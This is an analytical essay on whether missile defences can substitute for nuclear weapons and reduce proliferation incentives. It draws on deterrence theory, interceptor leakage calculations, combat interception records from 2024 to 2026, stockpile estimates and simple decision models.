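# Do missile defence and defensive technology reduce the incentive to acquire nuclear weapons?

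## What is the argument that defences can take the place of nuclear weapons?

Missile defence uses sensors and interceptors to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. Some strategists think that supplying states with missile defence can also slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because a state that can protect itself against missiles, or that shares in an ally's protection, has less reason to build a bomb. The obvious difficulty with this substitution argument is that nuclear weapons protect their owner by threatening terrible retaliation, while defences only limit the damage from an attack. It is therefore not clear how defences could replace nuclear weapons.

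Nine states have nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, count some thirty that explored acquiring them between the 1950s and the 1980s, most of which stopped short or turned back. They also see a revival of interest, especially among US allies who fear that Washington will withdraw from its old security arrangements. South Korean politicians and the president of Poland have spoken openly about nuclear options. If American promises now do less to discourage allies from seeking nuclear weapons, the question is whether American interceptors could make up the difference.

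### Punishment, denial and the nuclear umbrella

To deter is to persuade someone not to attack. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, for example with nuclear missiles carried on submarines, so that an attacker would regret even a successful attack. Deterrence by denial uses defences such as interceptor batteries to make an attack likely to fail, and so not worth starting.

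An attacker whose missiles are stopped by a good defence loses those missiles and can try again later, whereas one who provokes nuclear retaliation may be destroyed. A state can also threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion or a blockade, while an interceptor can stop only certain kinds of missile. Defence does have one clear advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on a threat that would be suicidal to carry out.

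Most states that rely on nuclear weapons for their security rely on an ally's. Extended deterrence, often called the nuclear umbrella, is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Allies have long doubted this promise. In 1959, Charles de Gaulle asked Dwight Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Paris or Berlin free. An ally therefore needs assurance, meaning whatever makes it confident that it will be protected. In *Assuring Allies and Partners*, the US Air Force major Courtney Moorman (2026) cites Colonel Luke Stover's point that only the ally can judge whether assurance has succeeded. A system may deter the adversary and still leave the ally nervous.

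Defences can deter an attack without being able to stop it completely. Moorman collects the older arguments for this. Thomas Schelling accepted that resistance too weak to stop an aggressor can still make the losses from aggression outweigh the gains. Herman Kahn thought planners had neglected defences because they focused on the least plausible case, an all-out surprise attack. Brad Roberts, writing about present-day systems, argues that even a modest defence undermines the threat of a very small salvo meant to frighten. The attacker would have to consider a much larger salvo, which risks all-out nuclear war.

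But a larger salvo carries that risk only if someone can retaliate. Kahn and Roberts had in mind the United States, which has both nuclear weapons and missile defences. A state with interceptors but no nuclear weapons gets the effect Roberts describes only if a nuclear-armed ally would retaliate on its behalf. His reasoning is a good argument for adding defences to the threat of retaliation, but a much weaker one for replacing that threat.

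### Latency and hedging

Between wanting a bomb and renouncing it there is a good deal of room. Nuclear latency means having the materials, skills and industry from which a state could make a weapon, whatever its intentions. Japan is the standard example. It has had much of the necessary technology, above all the ability to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably build a weapon within months, though they find little public evidence of active plans. (They themselves keep the word "latency" for capability that accumulates without any weapons plan. The broader usage is more convenient here, because outsiders often cannot tell.)

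Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, defines nuclear hedging as latency plus intent. Ariel Levite used the idea in *Never Say Never Again* (2002) to explain why the dozens of nuclear states feared in the 1960s never appeared. By his definition, a hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly with its own resources, but does not use it. Levite and Dalton call the most advanced stage of hedging the nuclear threshold, where a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one.

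Writers on alliances also use "hedging" to mean insuring against an ally who may not help, by buying more arms or seeking other partners. That need not involve nuclear technology. Here, the term refers only to nuclear hedging.

The distinction matters for judging success because a defence can at most change what a government wants. It leaves plutonium and laboratories in place, so a state that decides not to acquire nuclear weapons because it feels protected may still keep the means to build them in case the protection proves inadequate.

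### What a missile defence consists of

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes, coasts through space and then falls on its target. Each phase gives the defender a different opportunity to intercept it.

During the boost phase the missile is hot, slow and easy to see, but the defender has to be close to the launch site and act almost at once. The United States tried to intercept missiles in this phase with a laser carried in a converted airliner, but gave the project up in 2011. The midcourse phase lasts longer. American ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California target intercontinental missiles in this phase, and the SM-3, a smaller interceptor launched from ships or land sites, targets shorter-range missiles. In the terminal phase the warhead is on its way down. The American THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) system intercepts warheads in the upper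 part of the descent. The Patriot system's PAC-3 missile intercepts them in the lower part, where it can protect only a small area such as an airfield or a port.

A country can buy one layer of missile defence without the others, but one layer cannot replace another. Artillery shells fly below all of them. Stopping aircraft and cruise missiles, which fly low and can change course, requires other equipment or well-placed Patriot batteries. Countries with missile defence can therefore have very different levels of protection, and the share of warheads that get through depends on the system and the size of the attack.

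### Why states want the bomb

Whether defences can replace nuclear weapons depends on why a state wants the weapons. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) described a near-consensus among American policymakers and scholars of international relations that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat "that cannot be met through alternative means". Supporters of the substitution argument say that defences are one such alternative.

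Sagan wrote the article to show that the consensus was inadequate. He set out three motives, and a defence bears on them very unequally.

Security is the motive for acquiring nuclear weapons that missile defence can affect directly. Sagan's security model gives a state with a nuclear rival only two real options, which are to build its own weapons or to find a nuclear ally. Lesser measures, such as promises by nuclear states not to attack non-nuclear ones, may help for a while, but the model implies that suspicion will weaken them. Sagan does not list defences among the options, and their advocates have to show that interceptors would be a more lasting substitute than promises. States also seek nuclear weapons because of dangers other than a rival's missiles. Sagan names Israel, and possibly Pakistan, as states that sought them to counter conventional armies, which no missile defence would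 stop. South Africa's arsenal had another purpose that interceptors seem unable to serve. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, its government reportedly planned to reveal its few weapons, and if necessary test one over the ocean, to shock the United States into coming to its aid.

Domestic politics is the second motive. Scientists, officers and politicians may want a nuclear programme for the money, the standing or the votes. Sagan's main example is India's test of 1974. China had tested its first weapon ten years earlier, but India had not rushed to build its own or consistently sought a guarantee from a nuclear power. When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test, nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister two days before. Gandhi's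 public support, which had been at a low point, rose by a third in the following month. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of her reasons. If he is right about them, better air defences would have made no difference. At most, a joint interceptor programme might give scientists in ambitious laboratories the alternative work and prestige that Sagan recommends offering them. The restraint would then come from the contracts, whether or not the interceptors worked.

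The remaining motive is prestige, the belief that a state of a certain rank ought to have certain weapons. De Gaulle told Eisenhower that France would acquire atomic weapons to make its defence and foreign policy independent. West Germany, Italy and several other countries faced much the same Soviet threat and had the same reasons to doubt the American promise to protect them, but did not build a bomb. For a leader with de Gaulle's aims, missile defences provided by the United States would have been counterproductive, because they would have deepened the dependence he wanted to end. Prestige can also encourage restraint. In Sagan's account, Ukraine gave up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union partly because by the 1990s a new nuclear state would have been grouped with North Korea and Iraq.

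Scholars still argue over how much weight each motive deserves, and Farago (2025) thinks Sagan's article made choosing a model much harder. Sagan's warning about evidence is less controversial. Researchers too often observe a nuclear decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. The warning applies here because it is just as easy to see a country with missile defences and no bomb, and conclude that the defences are why it has no bomb.

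### Three claims under one name

People who say that defences reduce the incentive to acquire nuclear weapons can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The boldest version of this argument is that a state's own defences can replace a nuclear deterrent of its own. The state would then have to rely entirely on denial, that is, on blocking an attack. If the attacker has nuclear warheads, the defence must stop nearly all of them, or the government must accept less protection than the bomb would have given it. How much less it would accept depends partly on the expense, sanctions and danger of a preventive strike that acquiring the bomb would bring.

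A more modest claim is that defences shared by a patron can assure an ally that might otherwise want its own nuclear weapons. Moorman reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf opened this line of argument in *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012). Knopf started from a contradiction in American policy. To protect allies with nuclear weapons, the United States needs a sizeable arsenal ready for use. But the more ready the arsenal is, the less other countries believe American promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and those promises are also meant to discourage proliferation. Sagan had pointed to much the same tension in 1996, between nuclear guarantees to allies and the effort to make nuclear weapons look illegitimate. Knopf suggested that the contradiction might shrink if a patron could protect its allies without a nuclear guarantee,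 but he did not claim to have found a substitute and recommended further study. Moorman examines missile defence as a possible substitute in South Korea, Japan and Poland.

In this alliance version, the interceptors do not have to provide all of the ally's protection, because the patron still has its arsenal. They may help indirectly. A patron whose own cities have some protection may be readier to fight for an ally, which is Roberts's answer to de Gaulle's question. A base with American soldiers on it ties the two countries together even if its interceptors point the wrong way. Both effects can be real and make the nuclear umbrella more believable, but they do not show that an ally could do without it.

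The last claim is that if a defence can stop a handful of missiles, a hostile government may decide that a handful is not worth having. The George W. Bush administration planned to put ten interceptors in Poland to counter Iranian missiles that did not yet exist. Dissuasion is most plausible early, while the adversary's force is small and each additional missile strains its resources. An established missile power may respond to the same defence by building more missiles.

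### Where the argument can break

For a defence to keep a state from acquiring nuclear weapons, five things have to be true in turn.

1. The defence works well enough. Moorman cites an estimate of roughly 500 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles in North Korea, enough to overwhelm South Korea's interceptors.
2. The leaders who decide nuclear policy believe that it works. They may distrust a good system that they have never seen in combat, or put too much faith in a poor one.
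3. It answers the threat they actually fear. Missiles fired at Seoul from just across the border would fly too low for THAAD and arrive within minutes. The American site in Poland can do little about short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on Poland's northern border.
4. Security was their motive. A shield does not settle a quarrel between ministries or make a country feel like a great power.
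5. The adversary does not cancel the gain. It can add missiles, or it can apply pressure of another kind, as China did when it restricted South Korean entertainment, consumer goods and tourism after Seoul accepted THAAD. China also describes its nuclear modernisation as a response to American missile defence.

Moderate doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Suppose each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.9 per step, it is about 0.59. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they surely differ from country to country.

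The steps in the argument also depend on which claim is being made. An ally may feel assured even if the interceptors are mediocre, because its confidence rests on the patron that sent them. The weak point is then the patron's reliability, which a change of government can alter faster than any missile programme can. If the aim is to make missiles less attractive to an adversary, the argument depends on the beliefs and motives of the adversary's leaders, who have good reason to look for a way around the defence before they give up on missiles.

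## How much of a nuclear attack can missile defence stop?

The substitution argument holds only if the defence stops enough nuclear warheads. How many it stops depends on how reliable each interceptor is, how many the defender fires at each warhead, and how many warheads arrive. In recent wars, defenders have often reported stopping around 90% of the missiles fired at them, but those missiles carried conventional explosives. At the same rate, the nuclear warheads that got through could destroy several cities.

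### The leakage formula

Suppose each interceptor destroys its target with probability p and misses with probability 1 − p. If the defender fires n interceptors at each warhead, and misses are independent, the chance that a given warhead gets through is (1 − p)^n. This chance is called the leakage, and it is also the average share of the attacking warheads that get through.

The defence therefore stops a given warhead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To stop all of W warheads, it has to succeed W times in a row:

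P(no warhead gets through) = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^W

Wilkening, in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999), builds on this formula. He reports that American designers at the time expected p to be about 0.80 to 0.85. At p = 0.8 the formula gives these results:

| Interceptors per warhead | Leakage | Chance of stopping all of 10 warheads | Chance of stopping all of 50 warheads | Interceptors used against 50 |
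|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | about 0% | 50 |
| 2 | 4% | 66% | 13% | 100 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 92% | 67% | 150 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 98% | 92% | 200 |

Firing two interceptors at each warhead lets 4% of warheads through on average. In an attack with 50 warheads, that means an average of two get through, and the chance of stopping all 50 is about one in eight. Firing four at each warhead raises that chance to 92% but requires 200 interceptors. Wilkening treats four per warhead as a reasonable upper limit because a battery can track and guide only a limited number of interceptors at once.

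A defender can save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. At p = 0.8, this uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per warhead and still gives 4% leakage. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) points out that the defender must find out quickly and accurately whether the first shot hit. There must also be time for the second. A late second shot cannot travel far, so each site protects a smaller area, and the extra sites needed use up the saving. Wilkening calculates that the United States would typically need four to nine interceptor sites to defend itself this way, compared with one if it fired all the interceptors together.

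Layered defences can stop more warheads than a single system. If two systems each stop 97% of warheads, together they stop about 99.9% and have roughly a 90% chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack of that size. These figures hold only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons.

### What the formula leaves out

In practice, misses often have a common cause. If the radar never detects a warhead, or the computer mistakes it for a decoy, having more interceptors ready doesn't help. Wilkening therefore multiplies the chance of stopping each warhead by the chance that the system has detected, tracked and identified it correctly. If the system fails at any of these steps for just 1% of warheads, the 92% in the last row of the table falls to 56%. For an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads in a ten-warhead attack, all three steps must succeed for each warhead about 98% of the time,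 however many interceptors the defender fires.

Some failures disable the whole defence at once. A 1% risk of losing the only radar lowers the chance of stopping all 50 warheads only from 92% to 91%, but if the radar is lost, all 50 arrive. The Iran war may have damaged or destroyed several of the radars that guide THAAD, according to *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study of American munitions by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The United States had received only 13 of these radars.

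Decoys also weaken a defence, by raising the number of targets in the formula. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path. *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Glaser and Fetter, 2001) describes antisimulation, in which the attacker also puts the real warhead inside a balloon, so that it looks like the empty ones. The defender then has to shoot at everything. With two convincing decoys for each warhead, an attack with 50 warheads presents 150 targets, and four shots at each would take 600 interceptors. A defender with only 200 can fire just once at most targets, and on average about seven real warheads get through.

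Analysts disagree about whether a country such as North Korea could do this. Glaser and Fetter think that anyone able to build an intercontinental missile and a nuclear warhead could also deploy the balloons, though they acknowledge that the point is controversial. Wilkening was less sure. He cites reports that prototype American interceptors had distinguished warheads from fairly sophisticated decoys in tests, but adds that the claim is hard to verify. Balloons also stop working as decoys once they re-enter the atmosphere, because air resistance slows them much more than it slows a warhead. Terminal defences, which intercept warheads at that stage, are therefore harder to fool with balloons, but they have much less time to act.

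Swerving warheads reduce p, the chance that a single interceptor succeeds. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles were so badly made that they broke up and veered about as they fell. Iraq had not intended this, and the defenders' tests had not prepared them for it. Wilkening puts the success rate of a single Patriot interceptor in that war at 9% to 25%, and possibly lower, far below the original estimates. At 25%, even four interceptors per warhead would let nearly a third of the warheads through.

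An attacker can also fire a missile on a flatter path, so that it stays lower and arrives sooner. Wilkening assumes that THAAD cannot intercept anything below about 40 kilometres, and that the navy's ship-based system cannot intercept anything below about 70. Only the lowest layer of defence could stop a missile that flies beneath both. The shorter warning also leaves defenders no time to see whether their first interceptor hit before firing another.

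Missile defence does not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means, such as smuggling. Glaser and Fetter think, based on the record of drug smugglers, that a well-planned operation to smuggle a weapon into the United States would have at least a 90% chance of success. But they also think a government might hesitate, because it would have to hand one of its few bombs to agents abroad, trust them to use it only on orders, and accept the risk of discovery.

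### Why stopping 90% can be a failure

A defence against nuclear missiles should be judged by its chance of stopping all of them, because even one that gets through could be catastrophic. Glaser and Fetter estimate that a simple nuclear warhead of 10 to 20 kilotons could kill tens of thousands of people in a large city. The share of missiles stopped is a fair measure of a defence against conventional missiles, since one that gets through may destroy a building. Glaser and Fetter doubt that long-range conventional missiles do enough damage to justify a national missile defence at all.

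In the 2026 war Israel's defences stopped almost 90% of some 650 medium-range ballistic missiles, according to Times of Israel figures cited by Breaking Defense (2026). About 65 got through, and casualties were limited. If 13 of the 650 (one in fifty) had carried nuclear warheads and the defenders could not tell which, a defence that stops 90% of missiles would have had about a 25% chance of stopping all 13. To have a 90% chance, it would have had to stop more than 99% of missiles.

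Supporters of missile defence reply that defences can be useful without being perfect. Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, argues that the United States could usefully build enough defences against China to undermine Beijing's confidence in nuclear threats, without trying to protect the whole country. Like Roberts's case for modest defences, this argument assumes that the defending country can also retaliate. A country that cannot retaliate needs better defences. Wilkening made this point in 1999, writing that allied leaders who rely on defences "instead of deterrence" to protect their cities "will demand very good defense performance".

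He suggests, for example, a 50% chance that no warhead reaches an allied city during an entire war. To meet even that standard against 100 warheads, the ally would need two layers of defence with no significant shared failures. In each layer, interceptors would have to succeed at least 60% of the time and sensors at least 94%. The upper layer alone would need 400 THAAD interceptors, or 520 if the attacker could concentrate its fire on one of four sites. If North Korea had 100 missiles for South Korea and another 100 for Japan, the two countries together would need 1,040 for each to have that 50% chance. Before the 2026 war, the United States itself owned fewer than half that many.

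### What tests can tell

The interceptors in these calculations destroy a warhead by colliding with it, which is very hard to do. Glaser and Fetter count only five hits in the first 21 attempts above the atmosphere, even though the tests were carefully controlled. Most failures came from faulty components and did not show that the idea was unsound. Later designs have done better. By official counts, THAAD has hit its target in every completed intercept test since 2006, SM-3 in about four out of five, and the American homeland system in a little over half.

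There are so few tests that even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) explains how to calculate a margin of error for p, the probability of success. If X of N tests succeed, the estimate is p̂ = X/N, and the simplest 95% margin is ±1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). For five hits in 21 attempts, the estimate is 24%, plus or minus 18 percentage points.

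That approximation breaks down for a perfect record, where it gives a margin of zero. An interceptor with a true p of 0.83 would still hit 16 out of 16 targets about 5% of the time. A government relying on such a record to protect its cities therefore could not confidently tell whether p was 0.83 or 0.95. With two interceptors per warhead, the chance of stopping all 50 warheads is 23% if p is 0.83 and 88% if it is 0.95.

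The homeland system also shows how small a defence can be. It has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of 11 targets. Ellis, who wants much stronger defences, thinks that the 20 new interceptors on order probably won't keep pace even with North Korea. (Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a far larger shield, starts from much the same judgement.)

### The record in combat

Most combat figures come from governments with an interest in reassuring their citizens, and governments count in different ways. The United Arab Emirates is one example. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired at the Gulf states as well as Israel. By 3 March, according to official statistics collected by Reuters (2026), the UAE had detected 186 ballistic missiles and intercepted 172. Of the rest, 13 had fallen into the sea and one had landed on its territory.

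A week later the defence ministry's totals were 262 missiles detected, of which 19 fell into the sea and two hit land, leaving 241 interceptions. That is 92% of all the missiles detected, or 99% if those that fell into the sea are excluded on the assumption that the defenders rightly ignored them. Janes, the defence publisher, put the rate at 95%. It also noted that the ministry's first-day figures had amounted to a claim of 100%, which would have been unprecedented. Fainberg and Fadlon, who studied the UAE's defences up to the April ceasefire, also had to rely partly on the ministry's data, so their study is not a fully independent check.

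Even on the official figures, two missiles had landed within eleven days.

Israel has the longest recent record of missile defence. Iran attacked it with ballistic missiles in April and October 2024. In April, American ships used SM-3 interceptors in combat for the first time, firing between four and seven by CSIS's count. American officials said afterwards that about half of Iran's missiles had failed on their own, and commentators applied the same figure to later attacks. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* found that only about 10% had failed in October. The difference matters because counting missiles that failed on their own as successes for the defence makes the interceptors look better than they are.

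*How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the “12-Day War”?* infers from the 2024 attacks that a single Israeli Arrow interceptor works 80% to 90% of the time, and gives a success rate of more than 96% for two interceptors. The second figure follows from the first by the leakage formula, which assumes that misses are independent, so it should not count as separate evidence.

In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 missiles at Israel. The Israeli defence establishment claimed to have intercepted 86% of them, according to CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*. If that figure is right, the defences missed or allowed to fall about 77 missiles. American forces helped by firing more than 150 THAAD interceptors, nearly a quarter of their stock, according to Task & Purpose's *The US used nearly a quarter of its most advanced missile interceptors*.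 CSIS reports that they also fired about 80 SM-3s.

Strikes on Iran's missile forces also contributed to the high interception rates of 2026. CSIS reports that Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war, and that its rate of fire had fallen by 90% after a week. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* links the fall to American and Israeli strikes on missiles, factories and launchers. The Israeli military claimed to have disabled 70% of the launchers by the sixteenth day. A country with interceptors but no means of striking back would have faced more missiles for longer. Against a nuclear opponent, the first salvo could well be the most dangerous, because it would come before any such strikes had taken effect.

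Later in the year Saudi Arabia came under sustained attack, mainly from the Houthis in Yemen. The National's *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (2026) reports that the kingdom destroyed 252 of at least 278 missiles and drones between 27 June and 27 November. The figures come from one private group, Project Aurorah, whose founder called the result a significant military achievement. They combine slow drones with ballistic missiles, so p cannot be estimated for either. Of the 43 impacts on the ground, 17 were debris from weapons the defenders had hit, which interception rates leave out. A single missile attack on Riyadh's airport in October killed 13 people.

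In Ukraine, the shortage of interceptors has become as serious a problem as their accuracy. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* counts about 600 Patriot interceptors sent since 2022 and says that few reportedly remain. By August 2026, Russia was firing ballistic missiles every night, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). Ukraine was urgently asking for more interceptors, while some European governments kept theirs.

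### How quickly the interceptors run out

Interceptor stockpiles are secret, so the public figures are estimates. CSIS bases its own on Pentagon budget papers and reports of use. Small Wars Journal reproduces its estimate that the United States fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors in the 39 days before the April ceasefire. The Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) gives CSIS's upper estimates for other types, including 290 of 360 THAAD interceptors and 250 of 410 SM-3s.

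Fighting resumed in the summer. At the end of July, Korte (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes* that CSIS now put the remaining American stock at 759 to 827 Patriots and 234 to 278 THAADs. These numbers are uncertain, and CSIS had already raised its estimate of the pre-war THAAD stock from 360 to 452. The change probably reflects newer budget papers, which, as Park notes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, showed earlier orders arriving ahead of the old schedule. American officials deny that there is a shortage. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, gave no figures but said that the military had everything it needed and that people leaking "this nonsense" belonged in jail.

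America's partners also ran down their stocks quickly. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, an American research group, estimated early in the war that the UAE and Kuwait might have used about 75% of their Patriot interceptors, Bahrain 87% and Qatar 40%, according to The Jerusalem Post. Breaking Defense judges that defending Israel used up a larger share of the available American interceptors than of Iran's medium-range missiles, even though Iran was the side being bombed.

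Production is rising from a low base. Lockheed Martin makes some 600 to 650 of the latest Patriot interceptors and 96 THAADs a year, and about half of the Patriots go to other countries. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* (November 2026) lists contracts that would raise annual capacity to 2,000 Patriots by 2030 and to 400 THAADs. *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026) puts the Pentagon's long-term goal at nearly 14,000 of the two types together. But new factories take years to build. Park expects the first of the 3,203 Patriots in the 2027 budget request to arrive in May 2029, and thinks both stocks will take at least three years to return to their pre-war levels.

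Comparing the cost of interceptors with that of ballistic missiles is a more useful guide to missile defence than the usual comparison between a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone at about $50,000, a ratio of 80 to 1. CSIS says that American forces have rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, though the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Iran publishes no price for its ballistic missiles, but the defender spends more than the attacker whenever a missile costs less than the interceptors fired at it. Two Patriots cost about $8 million. Gulf News puts a THAAD interceptor at up to $12 million, so four would cost up to $48 million. A convincing decoy, such as a balloon, forces the defender to spend the same amount.

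Spending $48 million to save a city from a nuclear warhead would still be a bargain, but the supply of interceptors is a harder limit than their price. At four per warhead, the American THAAD stock at the end of July 2026 was enough for between 58 and 69 targets, even if every interceptor had been in the right place. Moorman puts the number of short- and medium-range missiles in North Korea at roughly 500. Firing four interceptors at each would take 2,000, or about three years of Patriot production at the current rate. Most of those missiles would presumably carry conventional warheads, but radar operators in Seoul or Tokyo could not reliably tell which ones were nuclear.

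## When does a defended state have less reason to want the bomb?

Even a defence that lets some warheads through reduces the damage an enemy can expect to do. The state's own nuclear weapons would then prevent less damage, so its government would have less reason to acquire them. Whether this changes the decision depends on how likely an attack is and how much a nuclear programme would cost.

### A simple decision rule

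A short formula shows how these quantities fit together. It is only an illustration: it does not come from the literature, and the numbers are made up. Suppose that:

- a is the chance of an attack in any one year
- L is the loss an attack would cause if nothing stopped it
- d is the share of that loss that defences prevent
- r is the proportion by which the state's own nuclear arsenal would cut the chance of attack
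- C is the yearly cost of acquiring and keeping the arsenal, including sanctions and the risk of a preventive attack

Without an arsenal, the state loses a × (1 − d) × L in an average year. An arsenal would save it a fraction r of that. The state therefore acquires nuclear weapons if

a × r × (1 − d) × L > C

If a state faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, its average loss without defences is 10 units a year. A nuclear arsenal that halved the chance of attack would save 5 units a year, so if the arsenal costs 3 units a year, the state builds it. If defences prevent 40% of the loss, the average falls to 6 units a year, and the arsenal would save 3 units, the same as it costs. If defences prevent more than 40%, the state is better off without the arsenal.

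If the chance of attack doubles to 2%, defences have to prevent more than 70% of the loss. If it doubles again, to 4%, they have to prevent more than 85%. A defence that was once good enough may therefore become inadequate as the threat grows. In South Korea and Poland, too, defences have provided less assurance as the threat has risen.

The cost of the programme, C, matters just as much. Raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%, and at 5 the state would not build the bomb even with no defences. Interceptors can change a state's decision only if the benefits of nuclear weapons exceed their costs by a fairly small margin. Many non-nuclear states with missile defences may never have been in that position.

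The share of the loss that a defence prevents, d, can also be much lower than the share of missiles it stops. If an attacker aims several warheads at one city, stopping most of them may save very little.

Most states that might receive American defences also have an American promise of protection. If the promise cuts the chance of attack by 20%, to 0.8%, defences need to prevent only 25% of the loss to remove the ally's reason to build a bomb. If it cuts the chance by 40% or more, the ally has no such reason even without defences. These figures depend on how much the ally itself trusts the promise, and interceptors can make up for a small loss of trust more easily than for a complete one.

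### How defences can make nuclear weapons more useful

Defences can substitute for a nuclear arsenal, which makes the arsenal worth less, but they can also make each weapon more useful to its owner. The rule so far covers only the first effect. Interceptors around missile silos and command centres help an arsenal survive a first strike. Those around cities make a threat to use nuclear weapons more believable, because the owner would suffer less from retaliation.

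To include this effect, suppose that r rises with the quality of the defences, so that r = 0.5 + 0.5d. The arsenal is then worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.5d) × (1 − d) = 5 × (1 − d²) units a year. Defences now have to prevent about 63% of the loss, instead of 40%, before the state decides against the bomb.

Deterrence by denial has the opposite effect and supports the substitution argument, because defences then also make an attack less likely. The thresholds fall if a perfect defence would halve the chance of attack and a partial one would reduce it in proportion. The table shows the results with and without each effect.

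| What defences do | Threshold for d if the yearly chance of attack starts at 1% | Threshold for d if it starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Only reduce the damage | 40% | 70% |
| Also make the arsenal more effective | 63% | 84% |
| Also discourage attack | 30% | 58% |
| All three | 47% | 73% |

Under the second assumption, a weak defence makes almost no difference. Preventing 20% of the loss lowers the arsenal's value from 5 units to 4.8, whereas under the simple rule it would fall to 4. A weak defence can even make the bomb more attractive. Suppose an arsenal without defences would cut the chance of attack by only 30%, perhaps because an enemy could easily destroy it, and that this figure rises steadily towards 100% as defences improve. If the programme costs 3.2 units a year, the state would not build the bomb without defences, but would build it with defences that prevent between about 6%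 and 52% of the loss.

The complementary effect is largest if the state would consider striking first. Suppose an enemy has 100 warheads and each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time. A defender that waits for the attack and fires three interceptors at each warhead needs 300 interceptors and has about a 45% chance of stopping every warhead. If the defender first destroys 90 warheads on the ground, it needs only 30 interceptors for a 92% chance of stopping the remaining 10.

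Glaser and Fetter write that critics during the Cold War commonly feared a partly protected superpower might be tempted to attack first in a crisis. They think the danger is much smaller between the United States and a minor nuclear state, which could not hope to destroy American forces. But according to an Arms Control Association article, even the first 100 interceptors planned for the American homeland would threaten the Russian and Chinese weapons expected to survive an American attack. The plan allowed four interceptors for each target, so 100 could engage 25 warheads. By Glaser and Fetter's count, China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States.

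The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have both nuclear weapons and missile defences, and none of them has treated the defences as a reason to give up the weapons. This is only weak evidence that the two are complements, because governments that face dangerous enemies have reason to want both, even if neither makes the other more useful. All five also had nuclear weapons before they had missile defences, and keeping an existing arsenal avoids much of the cost and danger of building a new one. Their behaviour is therefore little guide to what a country without the bomb would do if it had good defences.

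### Nuclear blackmail

A state may want nuclear weapons to resist threats as well as attacks. In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, warned that without missile defences hostile states could "hold our people hostage to nuclear blackmail". Powell (2003) used game theory to work out how much defences would help in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*.

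Powell started from the old puzzle that if two states can destroy each other, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Thomas Schelling answered that a state can still take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody intended. Each side then has to choose between giving in and holding on a little longer at a higher risk.

Powell defines a state's resolve, R, as the greatest risk of nuclear attack it would accept in order to win the dispute. Let w be the value of winning, s the cost of giving in, and D the cost of a nuclear attack. A state will accept a risk R as long as w(1 − R) − DR is at least −s. Its resolve is therefore

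R = (w + s) / (w + D)

If defences prevent a share d of the damage, D falls to (1 − d)D and resolve increases. For example, if w is 10, s is zero and D is 90, the state will accept a 10% risk of nuclear attack. If defences prevent half the damage, it will accept 18%, and if they prevent 90%, it will accept 53%. Most of the increase comes when the defences are already very good.

In this model, a crisis resembles an auction in which the bids are risks. The side willing to accept more risk wins, but both sides are exposed to the level of risk reached when the loser gives up. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one, because if everyone knew which side was more resolute, the other would give in at the start.

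Moderately good defences can create this uncertainty. Powell considers a dispute between the United States and a small nuclear state that is probably more determined. Without defences, the United States is unlikely to press the dispute very far. With moderate defences it presses harder, but its opponent still has good reason not to back down. In Powell's examples, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States rises as US defences improve, and falls below its original level only when they are almost flawless. The chance that a weapon gets through also rises before it falls.

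In the model, the United States runs more risk because the risk has become more worthwhile, not because anyone is overconfident about the defences. By its own values, it is better off on balance. Powell calls the numbers behind these examples suggestive, but the general result still matters for the decision rule because a, the chance of attack, can rise with d if a protected government becomes bolder.

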